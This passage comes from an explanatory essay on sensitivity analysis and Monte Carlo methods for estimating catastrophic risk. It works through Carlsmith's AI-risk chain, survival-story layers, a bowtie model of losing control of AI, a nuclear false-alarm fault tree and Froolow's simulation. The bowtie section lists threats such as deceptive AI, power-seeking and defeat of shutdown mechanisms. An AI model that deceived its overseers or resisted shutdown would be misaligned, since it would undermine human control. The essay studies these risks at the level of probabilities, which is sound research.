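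The two gates are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail or if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, which describes an OR gate. In the next sentence, they write that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent and nobody contains it, which describes an AND gate. If each safeguard failed independently with a probability of 30%, containment would fail 51% of the time under the OR gate and 9% under the AND gate.

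The six conditions also affect one another. If somebody builds a seed AI early, it may improve itself more slowly and be easier to contain, but researchers will have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals. A delay would therefore push two conditions in opposite directions, so an analyst who changed only one would misjudge the delay's effect.

### How the number of steps decides which route dominates

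In biological risk, each class of potential attacker can count as a separate route. Sandberg and Nelson, in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), asked whether the greater danger comes from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones. In their model, an actor must succeed at every step between intending an attack and causing a biological event. Powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones but more likely to succeed at each step.

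Under the model, if an event occurs, a powerful actor probably caused it, because a disadvantage at each step compounds over the whole chain. Suppose ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance of passing any step, and 10,000 weak ones each have a 10% chance. If they all try a four-step task, about 6.6 powerful actors and one weak actor will succeed on average. With only two steps, about eight powerful actors and 100 weak ones will.

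Sandberg and Nelson likewise find that weak actors quickly become the more likely source of catastrophe as the number of steps falls. A technology that removes steps can therefore raise the total risk and change which route is critical. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits success the most, so Sandberg and Nelson recommend making steps difficult and hard to bypass. Their model treats the steps as independent. If passing one step made the next one easier, a long chain would give less protection against weak actors.

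### Survival stories as layers of protection

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from four ways humanity could survive AI, which it calls "survival stories". In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make AI that powerful. With alignment, powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity. With oversight, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

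Each story acts as a layer of protection, and humanity is doomed only if all four fail. The probability of doom is the product of the four failure probabilities, each conditional on the earlier layers having failed. A fault tree represents this as an AND gate whose inputs are the failures. Whether a model should multiply the conditions for doom or the conditions for survival is a separate question about its structure.

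Cappelen and colleagues calculate the result for several imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
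| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The middle columns give the chance that each layer succeeds. The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper wrongly describes this as a gap in their chances of survival, which differ by a factor of only about three. These totals can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's 5.1%, because they cover thousands of years and use a different definition of existential risk.

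In this model, an extra percentage point of protection helps most in the layer that is already strongest. For the alignment fan, raising alignment from 50% to 60% lowers the probability of doom from 21.6% to 17.3%, while raising the technical plateau from 10% to 20% lowers it only to 19.2%. Ten points is a fifth of alignment's 50% chance of failure but only a ninth of the technical plateau's 90% chance.

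Cappelen and colleagues use the model to argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity still has a 20% risk left. To bring the total below 5%, she must also believe that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if the plateaus fail. Cappelen and colleagues think the obstacles facing each story make such confidence hard to justify.

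Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that the layers overlap. People may well oversee powerful AI by using other AI systems, which works only if those systems are aligned. If half of all oversight methods depend on alignment, then a failure of alignment removes half of them, and oversight's 50% chance of success falls to 25%. The moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes

0.50 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 9.4%

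Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. He then adds a third kind of oversight that depends on a ban, so only a third of the methods remain if both the ban and alignment fail. This raises the total to 10.4%.

This objection doesn't change the formula. The 50% for oversight is supposed to assume that alignment has already failed, so a forecaster who makes that assumption needs no correction. Grossi is criticizing forecasters who pick 50% for every layer because they have no idea, and who forget how much the failure of one layer weakens the others. His own figures depend on how he divides up the methods of oversight. With ten equally likely kinds, of which only one still worked, the total would be 11.9%. It can't exceed 12.5%, which is the result when oversight always fails.

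Counting any missing survival stories would lower the total. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung points out that the four stories may not cover every future in which humanity survives, such as one where many powerful AI systems exist at once and the aligned ones hold back the others. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story and agree that their method in principle gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubt that it overestimates the risk by much, because they think their stories already cover most of the main ways to survive. The result is an upper bound only if the probabilities for the four stories are right, and overlap between layers could make those too optimistic.

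Grossi doubts that anyone can put a number on the missing stories. A catch-all layer with a 50% chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's total to 3.1%. If the catch-all contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the total would be 0.39%. The total therefore depends heavily on unknown stories, but a forecaster who gave each new story 50% by default could make the risk as small as she liked by lengthening the list.

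His most damaging point for sensitivity analysis is that trying to strengthen one layer can weaken another. Suppose governments try to ban advanced AI and research funding dries up, but somebody builds a powerful system anyway, largely by letting AI improve itself. Researchers would then understand it less well, and oversight would be less likely to work. If the attempted ban raised the chance of a cultural plateau from 50% to 60% and changed nothing else, the moderate optimist's total risk would fall from 6.25% to 5%. If it also lowered the chance that oversight works from 50% to 40%, the total risk would be 6%, erasing most of the benefit.

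Cappelen and colleagues describe a similar conflict in the other direction. Safety technology that prevents an AI accident may also prevent the public alarm that would have led to a ban. In both cases, changing one probability while holding the others fixed gives the wrong estimate of an action's effect.

### Comparing pathways before totals

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone comparing two risk assessments should look at their pathways before their final probabilities. Two assessments can have the same total but differ in what would reduce it. The tree with the shared premise and a chain of two premises at 70% and 20% both give 14%. Removing either premise from the chain removes all the risk, but removing route A from the tree leaves 5%.

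Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish four pathways: AI systems that pursue unintended goals, people who misuse AI, organisations that fail to manage it, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. The pathways interact, since competition can weaken safeguards and organisational failures can give AI systems more access than they should have. Adding the four risks, or combining them as if they were independent, could therefore be misleading. Blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but Sienicki and Sienicki say an analyst must also check for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before claiming that the overall risk has fallen.

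An intervention can also change the probability of a later step by changing which catastrophes remain possible. Suppose there is an 8% chance of a catastrophe from which humanity would recover 90% of the time, and a separate 2% chance of one from which it would recover only half the time. The existential risk is 0.8% + 1% = 1.8%, and the chance of recovery after a catastrophe is 82%. Preventing the first kind of catastrophe lowers the existential risk to 1%, but it also lowers the chance of recovery after a catastrophe to 50%. Someone who looked only at the chance of recovery would think the intervention had made things worse.

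Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities for their pathways and do not rank the assumptions behind them. They expect sensitivity analysis to identify the most important assumptions only after researchers have built working models of the separate pathways and tied them to evidence.

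## Varying premises over plausible ranges

The slopes for Carlsmith's chain show how the final estimate changes when each premise moves by the same small amount. But an analyst is rarely equally unsure of every premise. She may be almost certain about incentives and have little idea how hard alignment will be. One-at-a-time analysis accounts for this by moving each input across the whole range she finds plausible while the others stay at her best guesses. A tornado diagram shows the results as horizontal bars, with the widest at the top, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado.

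### How to draw a tornado diagram

The method has five steps:

1. Give every input a best guess, a low value and a high value.
2. Calculate the result with every input at its best guess.
3. Move one input to its low value and then to its high value, leaving the others alone, and write down both results. Repeat this for each input.
4. Draw a bar for each input from its lower result to its higher one, and sort the bars by width.
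5. Move the inputs two at a time, and check whether the joint change differs from the sum of the two separate changes.

For six premises, steps 2 and 3 take 13 calculations. Step 5 takes up to 60 more, because there are 15 pairs of premises, each with four combinations of low and high values.

Choosing the ranges takes most of the judgement. If an analyst uses a range she is 90% sure of for one premise and the most extreme values she can imagine for another, the difference in standards will make the second bar longer. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask experts for four numbers per input: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The researchers then fit a probability distribution to the answers, so a range held with 60% confidence implies more doubt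 than an equally wide range held with 90% confidence.

### Two analysts, one model

Suppose two analysts accept all six of Carlsmith's credences as best guesses, and so agree on a risk estimate of 5.1%. The first distrusts technology forecasts but thinks she understands the other premises fairly well. The second trusts the forecasts but is very unsure how AI systems will behave and whether a world under their control would be a catastrophe. Their ranges for the premises are invented.

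| Premise | First analyst's range | Result | Bar width (points) | Second analyst's range | Result | Bar width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 25–90% | 2.0–7.1% | 5.1 | 55–75% | 4.3–5.9% | 1.6 |
| Alignment difficulty | 25–55% | 3.2–7.1% | 3.9 | 10–80% | 1.3–10.3% | 9.0 |
| Disempowerment | 30–50% | 3.9–6.4% | 2.6 | 20–70% | 2.6–9.0% | 6.4 |
| High-impact failures | 50–80% | 4.0–6.3% | 2.4 | 50–80% | 4.0–6.3% | 2.4 |
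| Incentives | 60–95% | 3.9–6.1% | 2.2 | 70–90% | 4.5–5.8% | 1.3 |
| Catastrophe | 85–100% | 4.6–5.4% | 0.8 | 50–100% | 2.7–5.4% | 2.7 |

The rows follow the order of the first analyst's bars. In the second analyst's diagram, which uses the same model, the timelines premise drops from first place to fifth, and the catastrophe premise rises from last to third.

In a chain, the ranking depends only on the ranges and the best guesses. Every premise has an elasticity of 1, so the ratio of a bar's width to the 5.1% estimate equals the ratio of the premise's range to its best guess. The first analyst's range for timelines is 65 percentage points wide around a best guess of 65%, so its bar is 5.1 percentage points wide, equal to the estimate itself. A tornado diagram of Carlsmith's argument therefore shows readers where the analyst feels unsure, which the analyst already knew when she chose the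 ranges.

Giving every premise the same range doesn't solve this, because the ranking would still depend on whether "the same" meant the same number of percentage points or the same proportion. It is better to state a reason for each end of every range, so that other people can dispute them. Evidence can then narrow a range, as recent AI progress does for timelines.

### Moving two premises at once

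The second analyst's estimate rises to 10.3% if only alignment difficulty is set to its high value, and to 9.0% if only disempowerment is. Adding the two increases to the original 5.1% gives 14.1%, but the estimate is 18.0% when both premises are set to their high values. The extra 3.9 points come from the interaction between the two premises. In a chain of multiplied premises, this interaction equals the original result times the two proportional changes, here 5.1% × 1.00 × 0.75.

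The interaction disappears if the analyst compares ratios instead of percentage points. Changing the estimate for alignment difficulty doubles the result, changing the one for disempowerment multiplies it by 1.75, and changing both multiplies it by 3.5, the product of the two. She can use the same comparison to check a larger model whose structure is hard to see. If changing two inputs together multiplies the result by more or less than the product of their separate effects, the model doesn't simply multiply them.

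When two routes lead to the same catastrophe, raising both probabilities can increase the total by less than the sum of the separate increases. In the earlier example with a shared premise C, the total is 14%. Raising route A from 20% to 40% gives 23%, and raising route B from 10% to 30% gives 22%. Adding both increases to 14% would give 31%, but raising both probabilities gives 29%, because the routes sometimes occur together.

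A tornado diagram also doesn't show how much the result can vary when all the premises change at once. The first analyst's bars all lie between 2.0% and 7.1%, but her six low values together give 0.5% and her six high values together give 18.8%. For the second analyst, the corresponding figures are 0.2% and 30.2%. How seriously to take these combinations depends on whether errors in the premises tend to go together, which the diagram cannot show either.

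### A bowtie model of losing control of AI

How inputs are grouped can change the ranking as much as the ranges chosen for them. A June 2026 study estimated the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, using a bowtie diagram with loss of control at the center. A fault tree on the left connects six threats to the loss of control, and an event tree on the right connects it to six kinds of consequence, including infrastructure collapse and human extinction. Barriers on both sides represent safeguards that might stop a threat or limit the harm.

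Only the left side affects the chance of losing control. Each threat has a base rate, which is its probability before any barrier acts, and each barrier has a probability of failing. Deceptive AI, for example, has a base rate of 20% and faces three barriers: training the AI to accept correction, monitoring it, and alignment techniques. With the most likely values, this route has a probability of

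0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The other five threats are runaway self-improvement, power-seeking, the permanent lock-in of an AI's values, the failure of shutdown mechanisms, and human misuse. Adding the probabilities for all six threats gives 12.4%, which is correct only if no two ever succeed together. Treating them as independent would give 11.8%, so the choice makes little difference.

Every input has a triangular distribution, defined by a low, a most likely and a high value. For the base rate of deceptive AI, these are 15%, 20% and 30%. A Monte Carlo simulation drew 1,000 random sets of inputs and gave a median of 12.8%, with 90% of the results between 11.3% and 14.4%.

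In the study's tornado diagram, the base rates of the threats have the largest effect. Setting all six to their low values gives an estimate of 8.2%, and setting them to their high values gives 17.9%. Alignment techniques have the second-largest effect, with estimates ranging from 11.5% to 14.1%. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each change the estimate by about 5% or 6% of its value in either direction, and access controls change it by about 4%.

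Much of the first bar's width comes from moving six inputs as one group. Readers can use the published inputs to try other groupings. The calculations below keep the remaining inputs at the averages of their distributions, and the same method reproduces the study's top two bars to within about 0.2 points.

| Inputs moved together | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| All 17 barriers on the left side | 6.9–21.6% |
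| All six base rates | 8.2–18.0% |
| Limits on computing power and model size (three barriers) | 11.4–14.4% |
| Alignment techniques (three barriers) | 11.5–14.3% |
| Base rate of misuse alone | 11.7–14.1% |

If all the barriers vary together, as the base rates did, they rank first. If each base rate varies separately, even the most influential one, misuse, has a slightly narrower bar than alignment techniques. Limits on computing power and model size would have a wider bar than alignment techniques, but the tornado diagram leaves them out, so someone who used the published ranking to set priorities would miss them.

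The ranges carry little information about the barriers. Each of the 17 barriers has a range of ten points either way, whether it is a kill switch or an international treaty, and the notes to the inputs often describe a value as inferred from a source that contains no such number. The ranking of the barriers therefore depends mainly on how many threats each one acts against and how large those threats are.

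The simulation draws a separate failure probability for alignment techniques against each of the three threats they act on. In a single run, they might fail 36% of the time against deceptive AI and 54% of the time against runaway self-improvement. If the doubt is about whether alignment research works at all, the three values should mostly rise and fall together. The tornado diagram moves them together, so the diagram and the simulation rest on opposite assumptions about the same barrier.

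Independent draws also explain why the simulation's 90% interval is so narrow. When the draws are independent, a high value for one threat is usually offset by lower values for others, which cancels much of the uncertainty. The interval is 3.1 percentage points wide, while varying the base rates alone in the tornado diagram moves the estimate across 9.7 points. The tornado diagram's span is wider partly because it uses the most extreme value of every range, while a 90% interval leaves out the tails. But if the six base rates rose and fell together and the barriers stayed fixed, the 90% interval would still run from about 9.6% to 16.4%, more than twice as wide as the published one.

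Errors in these inputs are unlikely to cancel so neatly. Several of the threats depend on how difficult alignment is, and the base rates draw on overlapping sources, including Carlsmith's report. If those sources are too pessimistic, several base rates are probably too high at once. The study acknowledges that it may underestimate correlated failures, but it also treats the narrow interval as a sign of robustness, when the interval is better read as a result of assuming independence.

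### A nuclear model with some data behind it

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) draws on more evidence but gives a far wider interval. It estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launches its missiles in response. In its fault tree, a false alarm has to reach national leaders, who then have to decide to launch. This can happen in calm periods or during a crisis, when a less well confirmed alarm may be enough.

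| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms from a single type of sensor, per year | 43 to 255 | US records, 1977–1983 |
| More serious alarms, usually with confirmation from a second type of sensor, per year | 0 or 2 | US records, 1977–1983 |
| Probability of a US–Russia crisis, per year | 0–6%, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
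| Probability that leaders launch after a top-level alarm in calm times | 0–100%, with low values more likely | One case, in 1995, without a launch |
| The same probability during a crisis | 0–100%, all equally likely | No cases |

The last two rows show how the model handles very little data. If every launch probability is assumed to be equally likely at first, and leaders then face n top-level alarms without launching, the average estimate of the launch probability becomes 1/(n+2). This is 50% with no alarms and 33% after one, the 1995 case in which Russian warning systems mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile. For three inputs about nuclear terrorism, the *Appendix and Supplement* by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) also allows any value from 0 to 100%, and calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary" because neither data nor expert judgement was available.

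The mean result was 2% a year and the median was 0.9%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The top of that interval is 350 times the bottom. In the bowtie study, which had no comparable records, the top is less than 1.3 times the bottom. A narrow interval can therefore come from narrow ranges and independent draws as easily as from good evidence.

Barrett and colleagues measured each input's influence by ranking their simulated results and checking how closely that order matched the order of the input's values. The most influential inputs included how long leaders have to decide, the number of serious alarms, whether an apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and the probability that leaders launch. Their relative importance changed with the level of tension and with whether the model allowed a launch in calm times. Excluding such launches halved the mean to 1%.

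The probability of nuclear terrorism had little influence on the result, even though its range was enormous. A terrorist attack could be mistaken for a missile attack, but in the model this produces top-level alarms far less often than ordinary false alarms do. An input to the nuclear model can therefore be very uncertain and still matter little if it belongs to a minor route, whereas in Carlsmith's chain a wide range for a premise always has a large effect on the estimate.

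In this model, changing one input can also change another. Barrett and colleagues reduced the assumed rate of false alarms, both past and present, and found that the risk fell less than proportionally. Their method treats each serious alarm that officers did not report to the leaders as evidence that officers will rarely report one in future. Fewer past alarms mean less of this evidence, so the estimated probability that they will report one rises. An analyst who changed the alarm rate but held that probability fixed would overstate the effect on risk.

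The historical record also provides a weak check on the total. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war would be grounds for rejecting a best estimate above about 8% a year. Their own estimate is not above this limit, but many other estimates would also meet it. They also warn that the alarm data were about three decades old and that their estimate for the probability of a crisis relies heavily on the Cold War.

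### Choosing steps and ranges in AI risk models

The length of the bars also depends on how finely an analyst divides the argument. Suppose she splits Carlsmith's alignment premise into two steps of about 63% each, which still multiply to 40%. If she varies each probability by ten points either way, the original premise has a bar 2.6 points long, but each of the two steps has a bar of only 1.6 points. The split alone would move alignment difficulty from joint first place to roughly level with timelines.

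Murray and colleagues see advantages in both fine and coarse divisions. Experts can estimate small steps more easily, and a detailed model can show which step is the bottleneck. But a detailed model leaves out routes an expert might have allowed for in a broader judgement. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for different steps, so that the combined estimate describes no coherent scenario. Murray and colleagues therefore keep splitting a step until an expert can estimate it, but stop if there are data on the step as a whole. They also leave out steps an attack could succeed without, and steps that would count the same cause of failure twice.

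To save effort, one paper doesn't estimate how AI would change any probability already above 85%, because raising it to 100% would multiply the result by less than 1.18. This works when the question is how much AI could raise a probability. It would be a mistake for Carlsmith's catastrophe premise, which starts at 95% but which a second analyst thought could be as low as 50%.

Their method still varies some inputs separately even though they probably change together. More people may attempt an attack if attacks become more likely to succeed, but the model does not link the two. A tornado bar for the probability of success would leave out the additional attackers and so understate the effect of that probability.

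A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from a successful attack. The paper divides the change in risk among these factors in proportion to the logarithm of the multiple by which each one increases. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the probability of success, for example, the paper would attribute a third of the increase in risk to the number of attackers and two thirds to the probability of success.

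No factor dominated across the nine models. The number of attempts was never the main cause of a change, and the leading factor in one scenario could be unimportant or even lower the risk in another. The paper also found that all four factors contributed to a similar degree to the spread of possible results.

These findings depend heavily on who supplied the ranges. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, a language model simulated five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues call the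 results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

In two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the models even showed current AI lowering the risk. The language model did argue that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. But it also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones for a world without AI, and that alone can lower an average. The paper calculates the average of a quantity as

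(low + 4 × best guess + high) / 6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attacks a year, with a range from 1 to 100, and the average is 23.5. If the best guess with AI is 12, with a range from 8 to 18, the average is 12.3. The best guess rises by a fifth, but the average falls by almost half because the second range has no long upper tail.

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each variable has a probability that depends on the variables leading into it. They expect researchers to start with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions, and use AI-assisted phishing as an example. One variable in the example is the increase in phishing caused by AI, which has four possible levels and may depend on how widely available the tools are and how well existing filters work.

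Jackson and colleagues suggest testing sensitivity by varying the probabilities of the root nodes, the variables that depend on nothing else in the network, and seeing which changes affect the final risk most. This can identify the outside conditions that matter, but it does not test the conditional probabilities that link the variables. If Carlsmith's argument were drawn as such a network, timelines would be the only root node, because his other five credences all depend on earlier premises. The tornado diagram would have a single bar and would omit alignment difficulty unless the analyst also varied the conditional probabilities.

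## Simulating uncertainty in all the premises at once

A tornado diagram varies only one or two premises at a time, so it can't show how likely the premises' values are to be mostly high or mostly low together. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for every premise, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of risk estimates. Such simulations are still uncommon for catastrophic AI risk. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, researchers in this area typically express uncertainty through narratives or a set of scenarios. One simulation based on Carlsmith's premises seemed to lower the risk estimate to less than a tenth of the figure from simple multiplication, but critics disputed whether it had lowered the estimate at all.

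### How a Monte Carlo simulation works

For a chain of premises, the method has five steps:

1. Give each premise a probability distribution, which says which values are plausible and how plausible each one is.
2. Draw one value at random from each distribution.
3. Multiply the values to get one possible total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Sort the totals and read off the mean, the median and the share of totals above or below any threshold.

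A credence of 40% already expresses doubt, and a distribution around it can be read as a measure of how far the credence could move if the analyst learned more. For example, she might have a 40% credence today that alignment is difficult, and expect that years of research would move it to either 10% or 70%, with equal chances.

Suppose she thinks this way about all six premises and her average for each equals Carlsmith's credence. The low and high values are invented.

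| Premise | Low value | High value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Incentives | 65% | 95% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 90% | 100% | 95% |

If the premises vary independently, there are 64 equally likely combinations, few enough to calculate them all instead of sampling at random. The totals run from 0.09% to 37.7%. Their mean is 5.1%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate, but their median is about 1.9%. About a third of the totals are below 1%, and a quarter are above the mean.

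A simulation would give nearly the same figures. With 5,000 draws, its mean would typically be within about 0.1 percentage points of the exact mean. More draws would reduce this error, but they can't correct a badly chosen range.

### Why the median falls and the mean does not

When inputs are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. For example, if two premises each have a probability of either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their mean is 25%, which is 50% × 50%, but their median is 9%.

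The median falls because a high value doesn't make up for a low one. Lowering a premise from 50% to 10% divides the product by five, while raising it to 90% multiplies the product by only 1.8. The mean stays at 25% because the product is so large when both premises are high. With six premises like these, the mean is 1.6% and the median is 0.07%. More than half of the mean comes from the one combination in 64 in which all six are high.

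Adding uncertainty doesn't always lower the median. If the probabilities of two premises each have a 10% chance of being zero and are otherwise 55.6%, the mean of their product is still 25%, but the median is 30.9%.

### When premises vary together

If inputs are not independent, the mean of the product changes too. For two inputs X and Y,

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + cov(X,Y)

where E means the average and cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Suppose the two premises are now either both 10% or both 90%. The product is 1% or 81%, and its mean is 41%. The covariance adds 16 percentage points to the original 25%. If one premise is always high when the other is low, the product is always 9%, and the covariance is −16 points.

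Proper conditional probabilities already include this adjustment. If the first premise turns out to be true, the analyst is probably in the case where both have a probability of 90%. Her credence in the second premise should then be

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%

and 50% × 82% is again 41%. Someone who conditions each premise on the earlier ones, as Carlsmith does, therefore gets the right mean by simple multiplication. If she also adds a positive covariance to a simulation built around those conditional figures, she counts the same dependence twice.

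An analyst who needs to simulate dependence can use a copula, a function that specifies how inputs move together while leaving the distribution of each one unchanged. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists copulas and Monte Carlo simulation among the tools for estimating AI risk. For AI risk, however, it is hard to find any evidence about how strong the dependence should be.

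### Dissolving the Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars, which suggests that other civilisations should exist, and the lack of any sign of them. Estimates of the number of civilisations often use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate of star formation, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins and the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the conflict comes from using a single number for each factor.

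Sandberg and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation arising at each star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilisations and almost no chance of being empty. But when they drew the factors at random, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a few crowded galaxies account for most of it.

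They then applied the method to the Drake equation itself. In each run, they picked one published estimate at random for each factor and multiplied the estimates together. The mean was 53 million detectable civilisations in the Milky Way and the median was 100, but 30% of the runs gave fewer than one. When they instead used distributions based on their own reading of the science, the mean was 27 million, the median was 0.32, and 52% of the runs gave fewer than one. Most of the uncertainty came from the rate at which life begins, which they gave a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

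Sandberg and colleagues concluded that nobody should be very surprised to find the galaxy empty. In their main analysis they treated the factors as uncorrelated, but they also tested two ways events in space could link them and found these made only a modest difference.

### Froolow's simulation of AI risk

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes as Froolow, applied the same method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest in which the Future Fund, a grant-maker, invited challenges to its views on AI. The essay uses a survey of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

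The questions were based on Carlsmith's premises, but they removed the 2070 deadline, added a step to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task, and assumed that somebody had invented artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Question, given all the earlier ones | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
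| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

Each average is a geometric mean of odds. Froolow in effect converted the answers to log-odds, averaged them and converted the result back to a probability. Log-odds are undefined for 0% and 100%, so Froolow changed those answers to 1% and 99%.

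The simulation had 5,000 runs. In each run, Froolow picked a respondent's answer at random for each question, so a single run could combine the opinions of six people. About half of the runs gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The geometric mean of odds across all the runs was 1.6%, which Froolow called the best estimate of the risk. Froolow also concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. The Future Fund had given 3% as an example of a figure that would greatly change its direction.

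Froolow explains that high and low answers don't cancel out. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give a product of about 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% to the last question can't raise it. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Schukraft cautioned in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

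### Which average is the probability

Several readers objected that 1.6% is not the probability of a catastrophe. One described a fair coin that decides which of two other coins to flip, where the first lands heads 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Before the fair coin is flipped, the chance that the next flip lands heads is 50%, the arithmetic mean of the two probabilities. Their geometric mean is 9.9%. It would also be 9.9% for tails, so the chances of heads and tails would add up to less than 20% instead of 100%.

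This example doesn't quite apply to Froolow's method, which averaged odds rather than probabilities. The two coins are mirror images, so the geometric mean of their odds gives the correct answer of 50%. But if one coin lands heads 1% of the time and the other 49%, the true chance of heads is 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. Suppose a bet pays $80 for heads and costs $20 for tails. It gains $5 on average, but someone who used the 9% figure would expect to lose $11 and would turn it down.

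The arithmetic mean of Froolow's runs was about 9.65%. The essay's results show that 1.6% is too low to be the overall probability, because a 5% chance that the risk is at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points by itself.

Multiplying the arithmetic means of the answers to the six questions gives 9.74% without a simulation, almost the same as the simulated mean, as the rule for independent inputs predicts. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore has two parts, and both come from how Froolow averaged the numbers. Using arithmetic means for the individual questions, as the simulation effectively does, lowers 18.7% to about 9.7%. Summarising the runs by the geometric mean of odds then lowers the estimate to 1.6%.

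Some of Froolow's critics accepted that the geometric mean of odds can be a good way to combine several people's forecasts of the same event. But it gives extra weight to very confident answers, so a few of them can change the result substantially. When Froolow removed extreme answers at a reader's suggestion, the result rose from 1.6% to around 7%. Once a person has settled on a distribution that expresses her own beliefs, she should bet at its arithmetic mean, because that is how often she expects the event to happen.

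A separate problem is that mixing different people's answers can lower the mean. Suppose an optimist gives 10% to each of six premises and a pessimist gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation draws each answer from either person at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because the draws ignore the correlation between each person's answers. Froolow acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters" but thought the conclusion would survive the correlations in the survey. When Froolow kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean rose to about 17%.

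### Why the Fermi argument does not transfer

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) explains why the same method answers the Fermi question but gives a misleading answer about AI. The article implements a version of Carlsmith's model in Analytica, a program for modelling uncertainty, and gradually increases the spread around his credences. As the spread grows, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean changes only slightly, and only because the model keeps the median of each premise fixed instead of its mean.

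According to the article, the Fermi question is about a quantile, a point in the distribution below which a given share of the results lies. The question is how likely it is that the number of civilisations is below one. More uncertainty puts more of the distribution below one, so an empty galaxy becomes more likely. The AI question is about the probability of a catastrophe, which is the mean of the distribution, and uncertainty alone doesn't lower the mean.

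The apparent effect also reverses if the model multiplies the probabilities of conditions for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if six problems are solved, and the probabilities of solving them have the same low and high values as in the earlier table. The mean chance of survival is 5.1% and the median is 1.9%, so the mean risk is 94.9% and the median risk is 98.1%. Someone who used the median would conclude that uncertainty makes the world more dangerous. Rewording Carlsmith's premises as negatives wouldn't cause this reversal, because it requires a different model in which survival needs several things to go right.

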